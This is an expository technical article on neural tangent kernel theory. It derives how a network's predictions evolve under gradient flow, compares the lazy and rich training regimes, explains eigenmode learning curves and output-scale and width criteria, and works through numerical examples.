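# When short derivations of neural network training dynamics hold beyond idealised conditions

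## From gradient descent to an equation for a network's predictions

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output f(x; θ), where θ is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the right answers. The theory of training dynamics concerns which examples the network fits first, how quickly it fits them, and what it ends up predicting for inputs outside the training set. Much of the theory starts with a few lines of calculus that use the way the parameters change to get an equation for how the network's predictions change. Theorists have derived many formulas from that equation, mostly under conditions that practical training runs meet only roughly, if at all. To judge how far the formulas hold outside those conditions, we need to know which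 step of the calculus depends on which condition.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of any deep learning system as an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture arranges simple operations in layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width. The numbers that the hidden neurons produce for a given input are called the network's hidden representation of that input, or its features.

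The dataset consists of inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ. The task takes the form of a training loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the dataset. The usual choice in this theory is the squared loss,

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

The learning rule is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, so θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Gradient flow is the same rule with infinitely small steps, so the parameters follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Actual training uses finite steps, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes gradient flow as a mathematical idealisation of small-step gradient descent, convenient because one can differentiate along the path.

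### The derivation

Write eᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for the error on training example i, and ∇f for the gradient of the network's output with respect to all parameters. The derivation then takes three lines:

1. dθ/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)
2. df(x; θ)/dt = ∇f(x; θ) · dθ/dt
3. df(x; θ)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

Line 1 is gradient flow with the gradient of the squared loss written out. Line 2 applies the chain rule, since the prediction at x changes only because the parameters change. Line 3 substitutes line 1 into line 2. The input x can be a training example or a new input, and the prediction at x changes at a rate equal to minus the sum, over the training points, of K times the error.

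K is the tangent kernel. A kernel is a symmetric function of two inputs that measures their similarity (formally, the table of its values over any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues, which any inner product guarantees). Two inputs are similar under the tangent kernel when raising the network's output on either one would change the parameters in similar directions. Suppose the output is too low on one training photograph. Training on that photograph raises the output there and on other photographs where the tangent kernel with the first is positive, lowers it where the kernel is negative, and leaves it unchanged where the kernel is zero.

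Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced and named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They wrote the equation for a general loss, where the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction replaces eᵢ. The derivation so far uses the squared loss only for convenience.

Nothing in the three lines is approximate. They make no assumption about width, depth or architecture, and they hold for a network of five neurons as well as for one of five billion. They need gradient flow, and they need an output that is differentiable in the parameters. (The popular ReLU nonlinearity, max(0, z), has a kink at zero, where the derivative does not exist. Jacot and colleagues assume a smooth nonlinearity in their proofs, remark that the assumption does not seem strictly necessary, and then run their experiments with ReLU.)

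Applying line 3 to the training points gives dL/dt = −Σᵢⱼ eᵢ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) eⱼ, which is never positive. The loss therefore never rises under gradient flow, and it keeps falling while any error remains, as long as every eigenvalue of the kernel table over the training set is above zero.

### Why it is not yet a solution

Line 3 would be a simple linear differential equation if K were constant. But K consists of gradients taken at the current parameters, which change during training. Calculating K at any point in training therefore requires the parameters at that point, and those are what we were trying to find.

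Zhao compares this with ordinary linear regression, where the errors obey an equation of the same form but the matrix depends only on the data and never changes. For a neural network, he writes, the only nonlinear difficulty is that the gradients may change during training. The loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the predictions, so the difficulty comes entirely from the map from parameters to predictions. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) describes the difficulty from a physicist's perspective. The tangent kernel is a sum over every parameter (trillions in the strongest current networks), it changes with time, and it depends on the random initial weights.

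The problem appears even in a network with two parameters, f(x; a, b) = abx, where one weight feeds into another. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax), so K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1.

If training starts at a = b = 0.1, the initial prediction is 0.01 and the initial kernel value K(1, 1) is 0.02. Gradient flow ends at a = b = 1, where the kernel value is 2, a hundred times larger. If the kernel stayed fixed at its starting value, the error would halve after about 35 units of time. It actually halves after about 2.3, because the kernel grows as the network learns.

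If training instead starts from a = 10, b = 0, the prediction has to rise from 0 to 1, about as far as before, but b needs to move only from 0 to about 0.1 and a hardly moves. The kernel value goes from 100 to 100.02, so treating it as constant introduces almost no error.

### Lazy and rich training

Starting from a = 10 illustrates the lazy regime, in which parameters and hidden representations move so little during training that the tangent kernel stays nearly fixed, even though the predictions change as much as fitting the data requires. Starting from a = 0.1 illustrates the rich regime, in which hidden representations and the kernel both change substantially. The toy network has one hidden neuron in both cases, so width does not explain the difference.

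The word "lazy" comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, who trace the behaviour to the scale of the model's output rather than to the number of parameters as such. Their definition goes through the linearised network, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters around a chosen starting point θ₀:

g(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

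The linearised network is linear in the parameters but can still be a complicated function of the input x. Its gradient with respect to the parameters doesn't change as they move, so its tangent kernel is exactly constant and line 3 becomes solvable. Any network stays close to its linearised version for the first moments of training. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the network and its linearised version stay close until training stops. Their working criterion for lazy training is that a small step reduces the loss by a large fraction but changes the gradients of the output by a much smaller fraction.

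The term "rich" comes from Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019), who call the lazy regime the "kernel regime" in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. Simon and colleagues compare the lazy and rich regimes to how materials respond to force. A small force deforms a material in proportion to the force and leaves its internal structure unchanged, while a large force changes that structure.

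A theorem by Jacot and colleagues about wide networks gave the lazy regime its place in the theory. They take fully connected networks with random Gaussian initial weights, divide each layer's weighted sums by the square root of the previous layer's width, and let the hidden widths go to infinity. In that limit, the tangent kernel converges to a non-random formula that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays constant throughout training. As width grows, each neuron's activity changes less during training, but the neurons' combined change remains large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) expresses the result in terms of the linearised network, which the original network follows exactly only at infinite width.

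At finite width the kernel changes during training, and Jacot and colleagues measured this change. They trained networks of depth four for 200 steps, from ten random starts at each width. At width 500 the kernel visibly grew, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, their narrower networks converged faster than the wide ones. They suggest that kernel growth may explain this, since multiplying the kernel by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it, as in the toy calculation.

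In the lazy regime, the kernel never changes, so nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how errors on the training set influence predictions on new inputs. Halverson concludes that a network in this limit learns no features and that this cannot be the essence of deep learning. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the same limitation. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) argues that the best trained networks outperform comparable random kernels by wide margins, which suggests that their gradients reorganise substantially during training. This accuracy gap is indirect evidence, and measuring the kernel directly is a better test.

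### The idealisations

Getting from line 3 to a formula that one can evaluate takes further assumptions. Six recur throughout this literature, and each removes something definite.

- Large width removes the kernel's dependence on the random initial weights and, with the scaling that Jacot and colleagues use, its movement during training.
- Tiny steps remove the curvature terms that a step of finite size adds to the change in each prediction.
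- Full batches, in which every step uses all the training examples, remove the sampling noise of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one example or a handful.
- Squared loss removes a nonlinearity in the error term, so that a fixed kernel makes the whole equation linear in the predictions.
- A fixed dataset removes any change in which inputs the sum runs over.
- Targets that do not depend on the network remove a feedback loop, in which a change in the predictions also changes the answers that the network is being trained towards.

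Line 3 is exact only with tiny steps and full batches. Small enough steps partly meet both requirements, since Chizat and colleagues treat gradient flow as an approximation to both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent. Large width keeps the kernel constant, and the other three conditions matter for solving the equation once it is. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues does not need fixed targets. It allows the training signal to come from another network that is itself changing, provided that the total signal over the run stays bounded as width grows.

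A seventh assumption, often unstated, is that the learning rule is plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step separately. This changes line 1, so the inner product in line 3 must include the same rescaling.

The conditions on the dataset and the targets separate two settings that are both called "tabular". Tabular data means rows and columns of mixed measurements, such as a spreadsheet of patients' ages, blood pressures and postcodes, with a diagnosis to predict. The dataset and the targets are normally fixed. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by acting, "tabular" describes a method that stores a separate number for every state or state-action pair, without a neural network. "Lookup-table reinforcement learning" is a clearer name. Once a network replaces the table, the program's behaviour usually determines which data it receives,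 and in many methods its own predictions enter the targets. A result about tabular data therefore doesn't support a claim about lookup-table reinforcement learning, or vice versa.

### Forecasts and identities along the run

Line 3 gives a forecast when it uses the infinite-width kernel, because we can then evaluate it before training from the architecture, the data and the learning rule. The kernel of a finite network at its actual initial weights also gives a forecast, since Simon and colleagues count the initialisation as part of the learning rule. A kernel measured at the end of training does not give a forecast, because it isn't available before training.

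Line 3 holds exactly throughout training if it uses the true kernel, which changes as the network trains, but evaluating it then requires quantities recorded during that same run. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) takes this approach, letting the kernel evolve and treating the frozen kernel as a special case. It states its results in quantities that depend on the path training took.

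When a forecast matches an experiment, the match is evidence about its assumptions, because the forecast could have been wrong. An identity matches by construction, so a close fit to the measured curve mostly confirms that the recording and the arithmetic were accurate. An identity can still be useful, for instance in tracing which training examples changed a given prediction and when, but it cannot be used to predict, before the run, what the network will learn.

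## What can be derived when the kernel stays fixed

If the tangent kernel keeps its starting value throughout training, line 3 of the derivation has a solution that fits on one line. Let K be the table of kernel values between the n training points, and let e be the list of the n training errors. Applied to the training points, line 3 becomes

de/dt = −Ke.

These are n equations, and each of them involves all n errors. The eigenvectors of K separate them. They are n perpendicular unit vectors uᵢ with Kuᵢ = λᵢuᵢ. Each one is a pattern of outputs over the training points, and any list of errors is a sum of such patterns. Let cᵢ = uᵢ · e be the amount of pattern i in the current errors. Taking the inner product of both sides with uᵢ gives dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢcᵢ, so

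cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢt).

Each pattern is an eigenmode, and its error shrinks at a rate set only by its eigenvalue λᵢ. The error falls by 90% in a time of 2.3/λᵢ. If λᵢ is zero, the error never shrinks.

For an input x outside the training set, let k(x) be the list of its kernel values with the training points, y the list of targets, and f₀ the network's initial outputs on the training points. Integrating line 3 from time 0 to t gives

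f(x, t) = f(x, 0) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − exp(−Kt)) (y − f₀),

where exp(−Kt) is the matrix with the same eigenvectors as K and eigenvalues exp(−λᵢt). If every λᵢ is positive, the exponential dies away and training ends at

f(x, ∞) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y + [f(x, 0) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ f₀].

The term before the bracket is kernel regression, a weighted sum of kernel values with weights K⁻¹y that fit every training target exactly. The bracket is the initial function minus the kernel regression fit to its values at the training points. This difference is zero at the training points but generally not elsewhere, so part of the random initial function remains after training.

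Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the initial function of a very wide network is a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With the usual zero-mean weights, the initial function averages to zero across random initialisations, so averaging the predictions of many networks removes the bracket, but it remains for a single network. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, drop the bracket by assuming that the outputs start at zero. Subtracting the initial output from the network's output ensures this.

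### Two nearly identical inputs

For example, two training points might have the kernel table [[1, 0.98], [0.98, 1]], labels (1, 0) and initial outputs of zero. The inputs are almost the same under the kernel, but their labels differ. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.98, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.02. The first corresponds to the average of the two outputs and the second to their difference. The average has to rise to 0.5 and the difference to 1, and the average approaches its target at 99 times the rate of the difference.

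| Time | Average learned | Difference learned | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 2% | 0.441, 0.421 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.548, 0.452 |
| 50 | 100% | 63% | 0.816, 0.184 |
| 230 | 100% | 99% | 0.995, 0.005 |

At t = 5, the average of the predictions on the two training points is right to four decimal places, but the network has yet to learn about 90% of the difference between them. For a test input whose kernel values with the training points are 0.99 and 0.97, the prediction is about 0.54 at t = 5 and 0.995 at the end of training. The final weights K⁻¹y are roughly 25.3 and −24.7, so the final prediction is a small difference between two large numbers that depends on the second decimal place of the kernel values.

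### Learning order, early stopping and label noise

After time t, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λᵢt) of the target in mode i. Modes with eigenvalues well above 1/t are almost fully fitted and those with eigenvalues well below 1/t are barely fitted, so stopping at time t acts as a filter that passes large-eigenvalue modes. A larger eigenvalue means that a larger fraction of the mode has been learned, but the mode's contribution to the fall in the loss also depends on how much of the target lies in it, since the loss in mode i falls at the rate λᵢcᵢ².

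Ridge regression filters in a similar way to early stopping. It adds a constant δ, the ridge, to the diagonal of K, which changes the fitted fraction to λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ). Setting δ = 1/t roughly matches a stopping time of t. In the two-point example at t = 5, ridge regression fits 91% of the average and 9.1% of the difference, compared with over 99.9% and 9.5% for early stopping. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) uses ridge regression as a stand-in for early stopping, relying on a 2019 theorem by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani that the two generalise similarly. This substitution is convenient because the average-case theory below applies directly to ridge regression.

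Label noise makes the stopping time matter. Suppose each target is a clean value plus independent noise of variance σ². Since the eigenvectors are perpendicular, every mode receives the same noise variance σ². If sᵢ is the clean target's component in mode i, and the outputs start at zero, the expected squared distance from the clean target in that mode is

exp(−2λᵢt) sᵢ² + (1 − exp(−λᵢt))² σ².

The sᵢ² term is the error from signal that training has not yet fitted, and the σ² term is the error from noise that it has fitted. Their sum is smallest at t = ln(1 + sᵢ²/σ²)/λᵢ. This time generally differs between modes, so no single stopping time is best for all of them. Early stopping works well when most of the signal is in modes with large eigenvalues, because training then fits the signal before it fits much of the noise.

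In the two-point example, suppose that both inputs have a true value of 0.5 and that noise produced the labels 1 and 0. The outputs at t = 5 are then much closer to the truth than the labels are. But suppose instead that the labels are correct, as with two similar photographs, one of an edible mushroom and one of a poisonous one. Stopping at t = 5 then loses the distinction between them. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case applies.

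### A formula for the average test error

The modes so far belong to one particular training set. To get the test error before drawing a training set, we need the modes of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs. These are functions φᵢ that satisfy

E[K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′)] = μᵢ φᵢ(x),

where the average runs over random inputs x′. Their products average to one when i = j and to zero otherwise. With enough training points, the leading eigenvalues of the table K are close to nμᵢ. If the inputs spread evenly over a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the φᵢ are sines and cosines. On a sphere they are spherical harmonics, which play the same part in higher dimensions.

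The formula needs the following quantities:

- n, the number of training examples
- μᵢ, the eigenvalue of mode i over the input distribution
- vᵢ, the coefficient of the true function in mode i, so that the true function is Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ(x)
- σ², the variance of the label noise
- δ, the ridge, which is zero for training to the end

From these one solves for a single positive number κ:

Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

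Then, writing Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ), the average squared error on new data is approximately

[n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)] × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²].

Here κ is a threshold that falls as the training set grows. Modes with μᵢ far above κ have Lᵢ near one, and modes with μᵢ far below it have Lᵢ near zero. Simon, Dickens and colleagues call Lᵢ the learnability of mode i. It is the average fraction of the mode's true coefficient that appears in the learned function. The right-hand bracket is the error from what the learner misses plus the noise in the test labels. The left-hand factor is at least one and measures overfitting, which occurs because the learner uses modes it can learn to fit part of what it cannot explain.

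Suppose a kernel has ten modes with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 20 training examples, no ridge and no noise. Solving for κ gives 0.091. Each large mode then has learnability 0.92, each small one has 0.011, and the overfitting factor is 1.74. If the true function is a single large mode with coefficient 1, the test error is 0.012. If it is a single small mode with the same coefficient, the error is 1.70, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Simon, Dickens and colleagues derive a condition for this kind of failure. The very first examples increase the error on mode i whenever μᵢ < Σⱼμⱼ² / (2(Σⱼμⱼ + δ)).

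In the made-up spectrum, the learnabilities add up to 20, the number of examples. This follows from a general theorem that does not depend on the approximation. Without a ridge, the learnabilities over any complete set of perpendicular functions sum to exactly n, and with a ridge they sum to less. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) describes the modes as competing in a zero-sum way to be learned, so a kernel that is better for some functions must be worse for others.

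This budget gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn parity, where the input is a string of d bits and the target is whether the number of ones is odd. Simon, Dickens and colleagues consider kernels that are unchanged when both inputs are rotated together, which include the infinite-width kernel of every fully connected network. They show that for any such kernel and odd d, parity has the smallest learnability among 2^(d−1) modes, so its learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 bits, getting the squared error down to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

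For high-dimensional data on a sphere, Bordelon and colleagues derive that kernel regression learns in stages as the dataset grows. The number of spherical harmonics of degree k in d dimensions grows like dᵏ/k!, and modes of the same degree share an eigenvalue. With a number of examples proportional to dˡ, the regression has learned the modes of degree below l, is partway through degree l, and has learned essentially nothing above it. It therefore learns modes with large eigenvalues first with more data, just as it does with more training time. The total error can still fall smoothly. If the squared coefficients vᵢ² fall off as i^(−a) and the eigenvalues as i^(−b), the noise-free error without a ridge falls as n^(−min(a − 1, 2b)).

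How much more data helps also depends on training time. When gradient flow uses the average loss per example instead of the sum, a ridge of δ corresponds to a training time of n/δ. Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that, for power-law eigenvalues, κ is close to δ/n when this time is short, so adding data at a fixed training time barely changes the error. When the time is long, κ settles at its no-ridge value, and only more data helps. They suggest this explains the "deep bootstrap", a finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks trained for the same number of steps do about equally well on small and large datasets until the small dataset has been fitted. Their kernel calculation closely matched the measured kernel curves on a two-class version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The curves for a convolutional network (a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs) have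 a similar shape, but this comparison is looser because both the data and the model differ.

### Where the formula comes from

The derivation is difficult because the training set is random. The error of kernel regression involves the inverse of a matrix built from the sampled inputs, and averaging that inverse over training sets does not give the same result as inverting the average matrix.

Bordelon and colleagues derive their formula by considering the effect of adding one training example. A standard identity for updating a matrix inverse gives the exact change as a ratio of two random quantities. They average the numerator and denominator separately, treat the number of examples as continuous, and solve the resulting differential equation. They get the same answer with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. A change of variables turns their formula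 into the noise-free version of the one above.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues use the learnability budget to avoid most of the technical mathematics. They replace the kernel's modes with independent Gaussian variables. Under this assumption, the learned coefficient in each mode is on average the true coefficient times μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ). They show that κ is the same for every mode by working out what changes when one mode is removed. The budget then fixes κ, and differentiating with respect to the eigenvalues gives the variance of the learned coefficients, and from that the test error.

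*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives the result in a few lines of algebra after setting up tools from random matrix theory. The paper treats the covariance of the sampled data as the true covariance multiplied by noise. In the averages needed for the derivation, the sample covariance can be replaced by the true one if the ridge is also rescaled. The rescaled ridge is κ, which can be positive even when the original ridge is zero. This is why kernel regression can leave small-eigenvalue modes almost unlearned even without an explicit penalty.

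None of these arguments proves the formula for realistic data. It becomes exact when the modes behave as independent Gaussian variables and n grows in proportion to the number of modes in each range of eigenvalues. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, write that these conditions "emphatically do not apply" to any realistic case. They use the formula anyway because its errors have repeatedly been small in experiments, even at modest n.

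### How well it matched

Bordelon and colleagues first tested kernel regression with tangent kernels on synthetic data from a sphere. Averaged over 50 trials, the error in each group of modes followed the predicted curves. They then trained finite networks, including a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 hidden neurons on 30-dimensional inputs and a four-layer network with 500 neurons per hidden layer. As predicted, the four-layer network began to learn degree-2 targets only after about 200 examples and did not learn degree-4 targets over the range tested. The predictions also matched the results for a network of width 8,000 trained on the outputs of another random network. On 8,000 MNIST images, the predicted total error agreed with the errors of both kernel regression and a trained network. Bordelon and colleagues call the fits perfect or excellent, based on plots in which the measured points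 lie on the predicted curves.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of width 500 on a circle, a hypercube, a sphere, and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both learnability and test error agreed well with the formula. On one of these tasks they also varied the width from infinity down to 20, and agreement remained good even for the narrow networks, which one might not expect of an infinite-width theory. The tasks were small, though, and the evidence is much less favourable for networks trained in the usual way. For bigger kernels, they cite Wei and colleagues (2022), who found excellent agreement between similar equations and kernel regression on CIFAR-100 using the tangent kernels of actual ResNets.

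### What must be known about the data

The architecture determines the kernel, but the eigenvalues μᵢ also depend on the distribution of inputs. The coefficients vᵢ depend on the true function the network is supposed to learn, and the noise level must also be specified. The modes have a known closed form for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, but researchers estimate them for photographs. In the MNIST test, Bordelon and colleagues computed the eigenvalues and coefficients from all 8,000 images and their labels, including the test data. This is a fair check of the mathematics, but someone with only a training set could not have made the same prediction.

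The generalisation error depends on the target's coefficients in the kernel's eigenmodes as well as on the eigenvalues. Canatar and Pehlevan, in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), measure how well a kernel matches a task by the cumulative power, the share of the target's squared coefficients that lies in the leading modes. If the eigenvalues drop sharply after some mode, and there are just enough examples to learn the modes before the drop, the error relative to the target's total power is about one minus the cumulative power at that point. Any part of the target in modes with eigenvalue zero cannot be learned with any amount of data. Lavie and colleagues likewise reduce generalisation in the lazy regime to the alignment between the target and the kernel's leading modes.

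If the ridge is positive, one can estimate the test error without knowing the true function. The same theory gives the training error as (δ/nκ)² times the test error, so one can fit the model, measure its training error and divide by this factor. This works only after fitting, and it fails when the ridge is zero because the training error is then zero whatever the test error is.

Karkada and colleagues came closer to a real forecast by finding an approximate formula for the modes that doesn't require building or diagonalising a kernel table. They start with the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose eigenvectors are the principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) and whose eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂, … are the variances along them. They propose that the modes of a rotation-invariant kernel are close to Hermite polynomials in the principal components, which are perpendicular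 to one another under a Gaussian distribution. Each mode's eigenvalue is the product of the matching variances times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For example, a mode built from the product of the first two components has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂.

They proved the approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases and tested it on images. It gave accurate learning curves on CIFAR-5m (several million synthetic CIFAR-10-style images), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The tasks included distinguishing vehicles from animals and prime from composite digits. The curves had the correct constants as well as the correct trend, so they gave the number of examples needed to reach a given error.

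This forecast still needs substantial inputs. Karkada and colleagues typically used 80,000 labelled samples and 30,000 polynomials to estimate the target's coefficients. Ordinary linear regression estimated them badly, and a simpler greedy method often failed on real labels, because the polynomials overlap slightly when the data are not exactly Gaussian. Removing the overlaps one polynomial at a time fixed this. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that fully expanding the target would be as hard as solving the original learning problem. However, they can reuse the coefficients for one task with any kernel of the same type.

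The approximation breaks down when the kernel is too narrow relative to the spread of the data. For kernels with a kink, including the ReLU tangent kernel, it also requires data that vary in many directions, and the images in the SVHN and ImageNet tests of the modes were rescaled to help with this. The predicted eigenvalues for these kernels eventually grow without bound as the degree rises, so the series was cut off, usually between degree 5 and 10. The predictions became less accurate as the data became simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to a spreadsheet of mushroom measurements, because simpler data look less Gaussian.

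They also trained three-layer ReLU networks in the rich regime, on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m, with one Hermite polynomial at a time as the target. The networks still learned polynomials with larger predicted eigenvalues faster. With a fixed kernel, the time to reach a given error is proportional to one over the eigenvalue, but in these networks, whose kernel changes during training, it grew only as one over the square root of the eigenvalue.

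## The conditions that keep the kernel nearly fixed

The formulas of the previous section require the tangent kernel to keep its starting value throughout training. This happens at infinite width, but it also happened in the network with a single hidden neuron that started from a = 10 and b = 0. Chizat and colleagues explain both cases by the scale of the output. If a tiny change in the parameters is enough to fit the targets, training ends before the gradients have changed much.

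### The output-scale criterion

To turn Chizat and colleagues' criterion for lazy training into a formula, let J be the table of the outputs' gradients, with one row per training example, so that K = JJᵀ. Let H be the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A step with learning rate η moves the parameters a distance η‖∇L‖. The loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L, while J changes by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖ ‖H‖/‖J‖. For the squared loss, L = ½‖e‖² and ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖J‖ ‖e‖. The gradients therefore change by a much smaller fraction than the loss whenever

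ρ = ‖e‖ ‖H‖ / ‖J‖² ≪ 1,

where e is the list of initial errors and ‖J‖² is the largest eigenvalue of K. A small ρ is enough for lazy training, though training can also be lazy when ρ is large.

Multiplying the output by α multiplies both J and H by α, so ‖H‖/‖J‖² falls by a factor of α. If the initial errors stay the same size, ρ also falls by a factor of α. This argument is not specific to neural networks.

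A simple example is the model f = α(ab − 1), with a = b = 1 at the start and a target of 1. The kernel is α²(a² + b²), ‖H‖ is α, and the initial error has size 1, so ρ = 1/(2α). Under gradient flow a and b stay equal, and training ends when a² = 1 + 1/α, so the kernel grows by a fraction 1/α of its initial value.

| Network | ρ at the start | Final a and b | Kernel, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
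| ab − 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 2 to 4 |
| 100(ab − 1) | 0.005 | 1.005 | 20,000 to 20,200 |
| 100ab | 0.495 | 0.1 | 20,000 to 200 |

With α = 1, the kernel doubles and the error halves about 21% sooner than it would with a fixed kernel. With α = 100, the kernel grows by 1% and the halving time differs by 0.3% from the fixed-kernel value. The network 100ab has the same large scale but starts with an output of 100, so its initial error is 99 and the parameters have to shrink by a factor of ten to remove it. A large scale makes training lazy only if the initial output is small compared with that scale.

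The criterion also distinguishes between the two starting points for f = ab given at the beginning of the report. Starting from a = 10 and b = 0 gives ρ = 0.01, while a = b = 0.1 gives ρ = 49.5.

In deeper networks, the scale is easy to change through the initial weights. If a ReLU network has q layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by σ multiplies the output by σ^q. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior* (2022) uses this to move networks of a given width from rich training (small σ) to lazy training (large σ). The balance of weights between layers also matters, as *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows by solving the dynamics of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers. In networks that narrow from input to output, a large imbalance in one direction gives lazy training. A large imbalance in the other direction gives a lazy phase followed by a delayed rich one,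 so a check at the start of training can't guarantee that the whole run will be lazy.

For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove that after a training time equivalent to k gradient steps of suitable size, the gap between the network and its linearised version is at most roughly k²ρ times the initial error. Eigenmodes with small eigenvalues take many steps to learn, so ρ must be much smaller for the guarantee to cover them than for it to cover only the leading modes.

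### Why width has the same effect

In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the output is a prefactor times the sum of the neurons' contributions. With a prefactor of 1/√m, raising the output by 1 requires the contributions to rise by √m in total, or 1/√m each, so the change required of each neuron shrinks as m grows. With a prefactor of 1/m, the total must rise by m, so each contribution must change by about 1 regardless of width.

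The criterion gives the same answer. Write c for the prefactor. Each neuron has its own parameters, so the squared gradients add up and ‖J‖² grows like c²m. The second derivatives don't mix parameters from different neurons, so ‖H‖ stays of order c. If the neurons' initial contributions average to zero, the initial output is of order c√m, and the initial error is at most this plus the size of the target. Substituting these into ρ gives

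ρ ≲ 1/√m + 1/(cm).

With a prefactor of c = 1/√m, both terms are 1/√m, and a width m of 10,000 acts like an output scale of about 100. Any prefactor that shrinks more slowly than 1/m also leads to lazy training as the network widens. With c = 1/m, the last term stays at 1, and networks can still change their representations in the infinite-width limit, which is called the mean-field limit.

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues uses the 1/√m scaling, so increasing the width also increases the effective output scale. Without that scaling, increasing the width doesn't make the kernel constant.

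### One number from lazy to rich

A parameterisation is a rule that sets how the prefactor and each layer's initial weights and learning rate depend on width. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows that only one of these choices is free if training is to behave sensibly.

Karkada's derivation uses a linear network with three layers. The nine unknowns are, for each layer, the initial weight scale, the multiplier that sets the size of the gradient, and the amount by which training changes the layer's output. He requires the final output to change at a rate that does not depend on width, every layer's change to help reduce the loss, and every layer's own weights to contribute to that layer's change. These requirements remove six unknowns, and giving the neurons in both hidden layers initial values of order one removes two more. The remaining unknown is the size of the change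 in the hidden representation, which can scale as m^r with r anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

The hidden representation has length of order √m, so it changes by a fraction of about m^(r − 1/2). Linearising the network omits a change in the output of order m^(2r − 1).

| r | Relative change in the hidden representation at width 10,000 | Part missed by the linearised network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
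| 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

These values leave out constants and describe a single step. At r = 0 the network is in the lazy regime, and at r = 1/2 it has the maximal-update parameterisation, or μP. In finite networks, the change between these regimes is gradual. At infinite width, every r below 1/2 gives a constant kernel, and only r = 1/2 lets the representation change.

One can also start from the lazy network, divide its output by m^r and multiply its learning rate by m^(2r). Karkada notes that experimenters who keep the divisor fixed while varying width unintentionally change r. For example, dividing by 10 corresponds to r = 1/2 at width 100 but r = 1/4 at width 10,000.

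Default settings in common software lie outside this range. Karkada trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with these settings, and training diverged at large width. To see the divergence at practical widths, he had to raise the learning rate to 1, ten times the value in his other experiments. Training was stable at ordinary widths and learning rates, which he takes as a sign that standard networks may behave more like rich ones.

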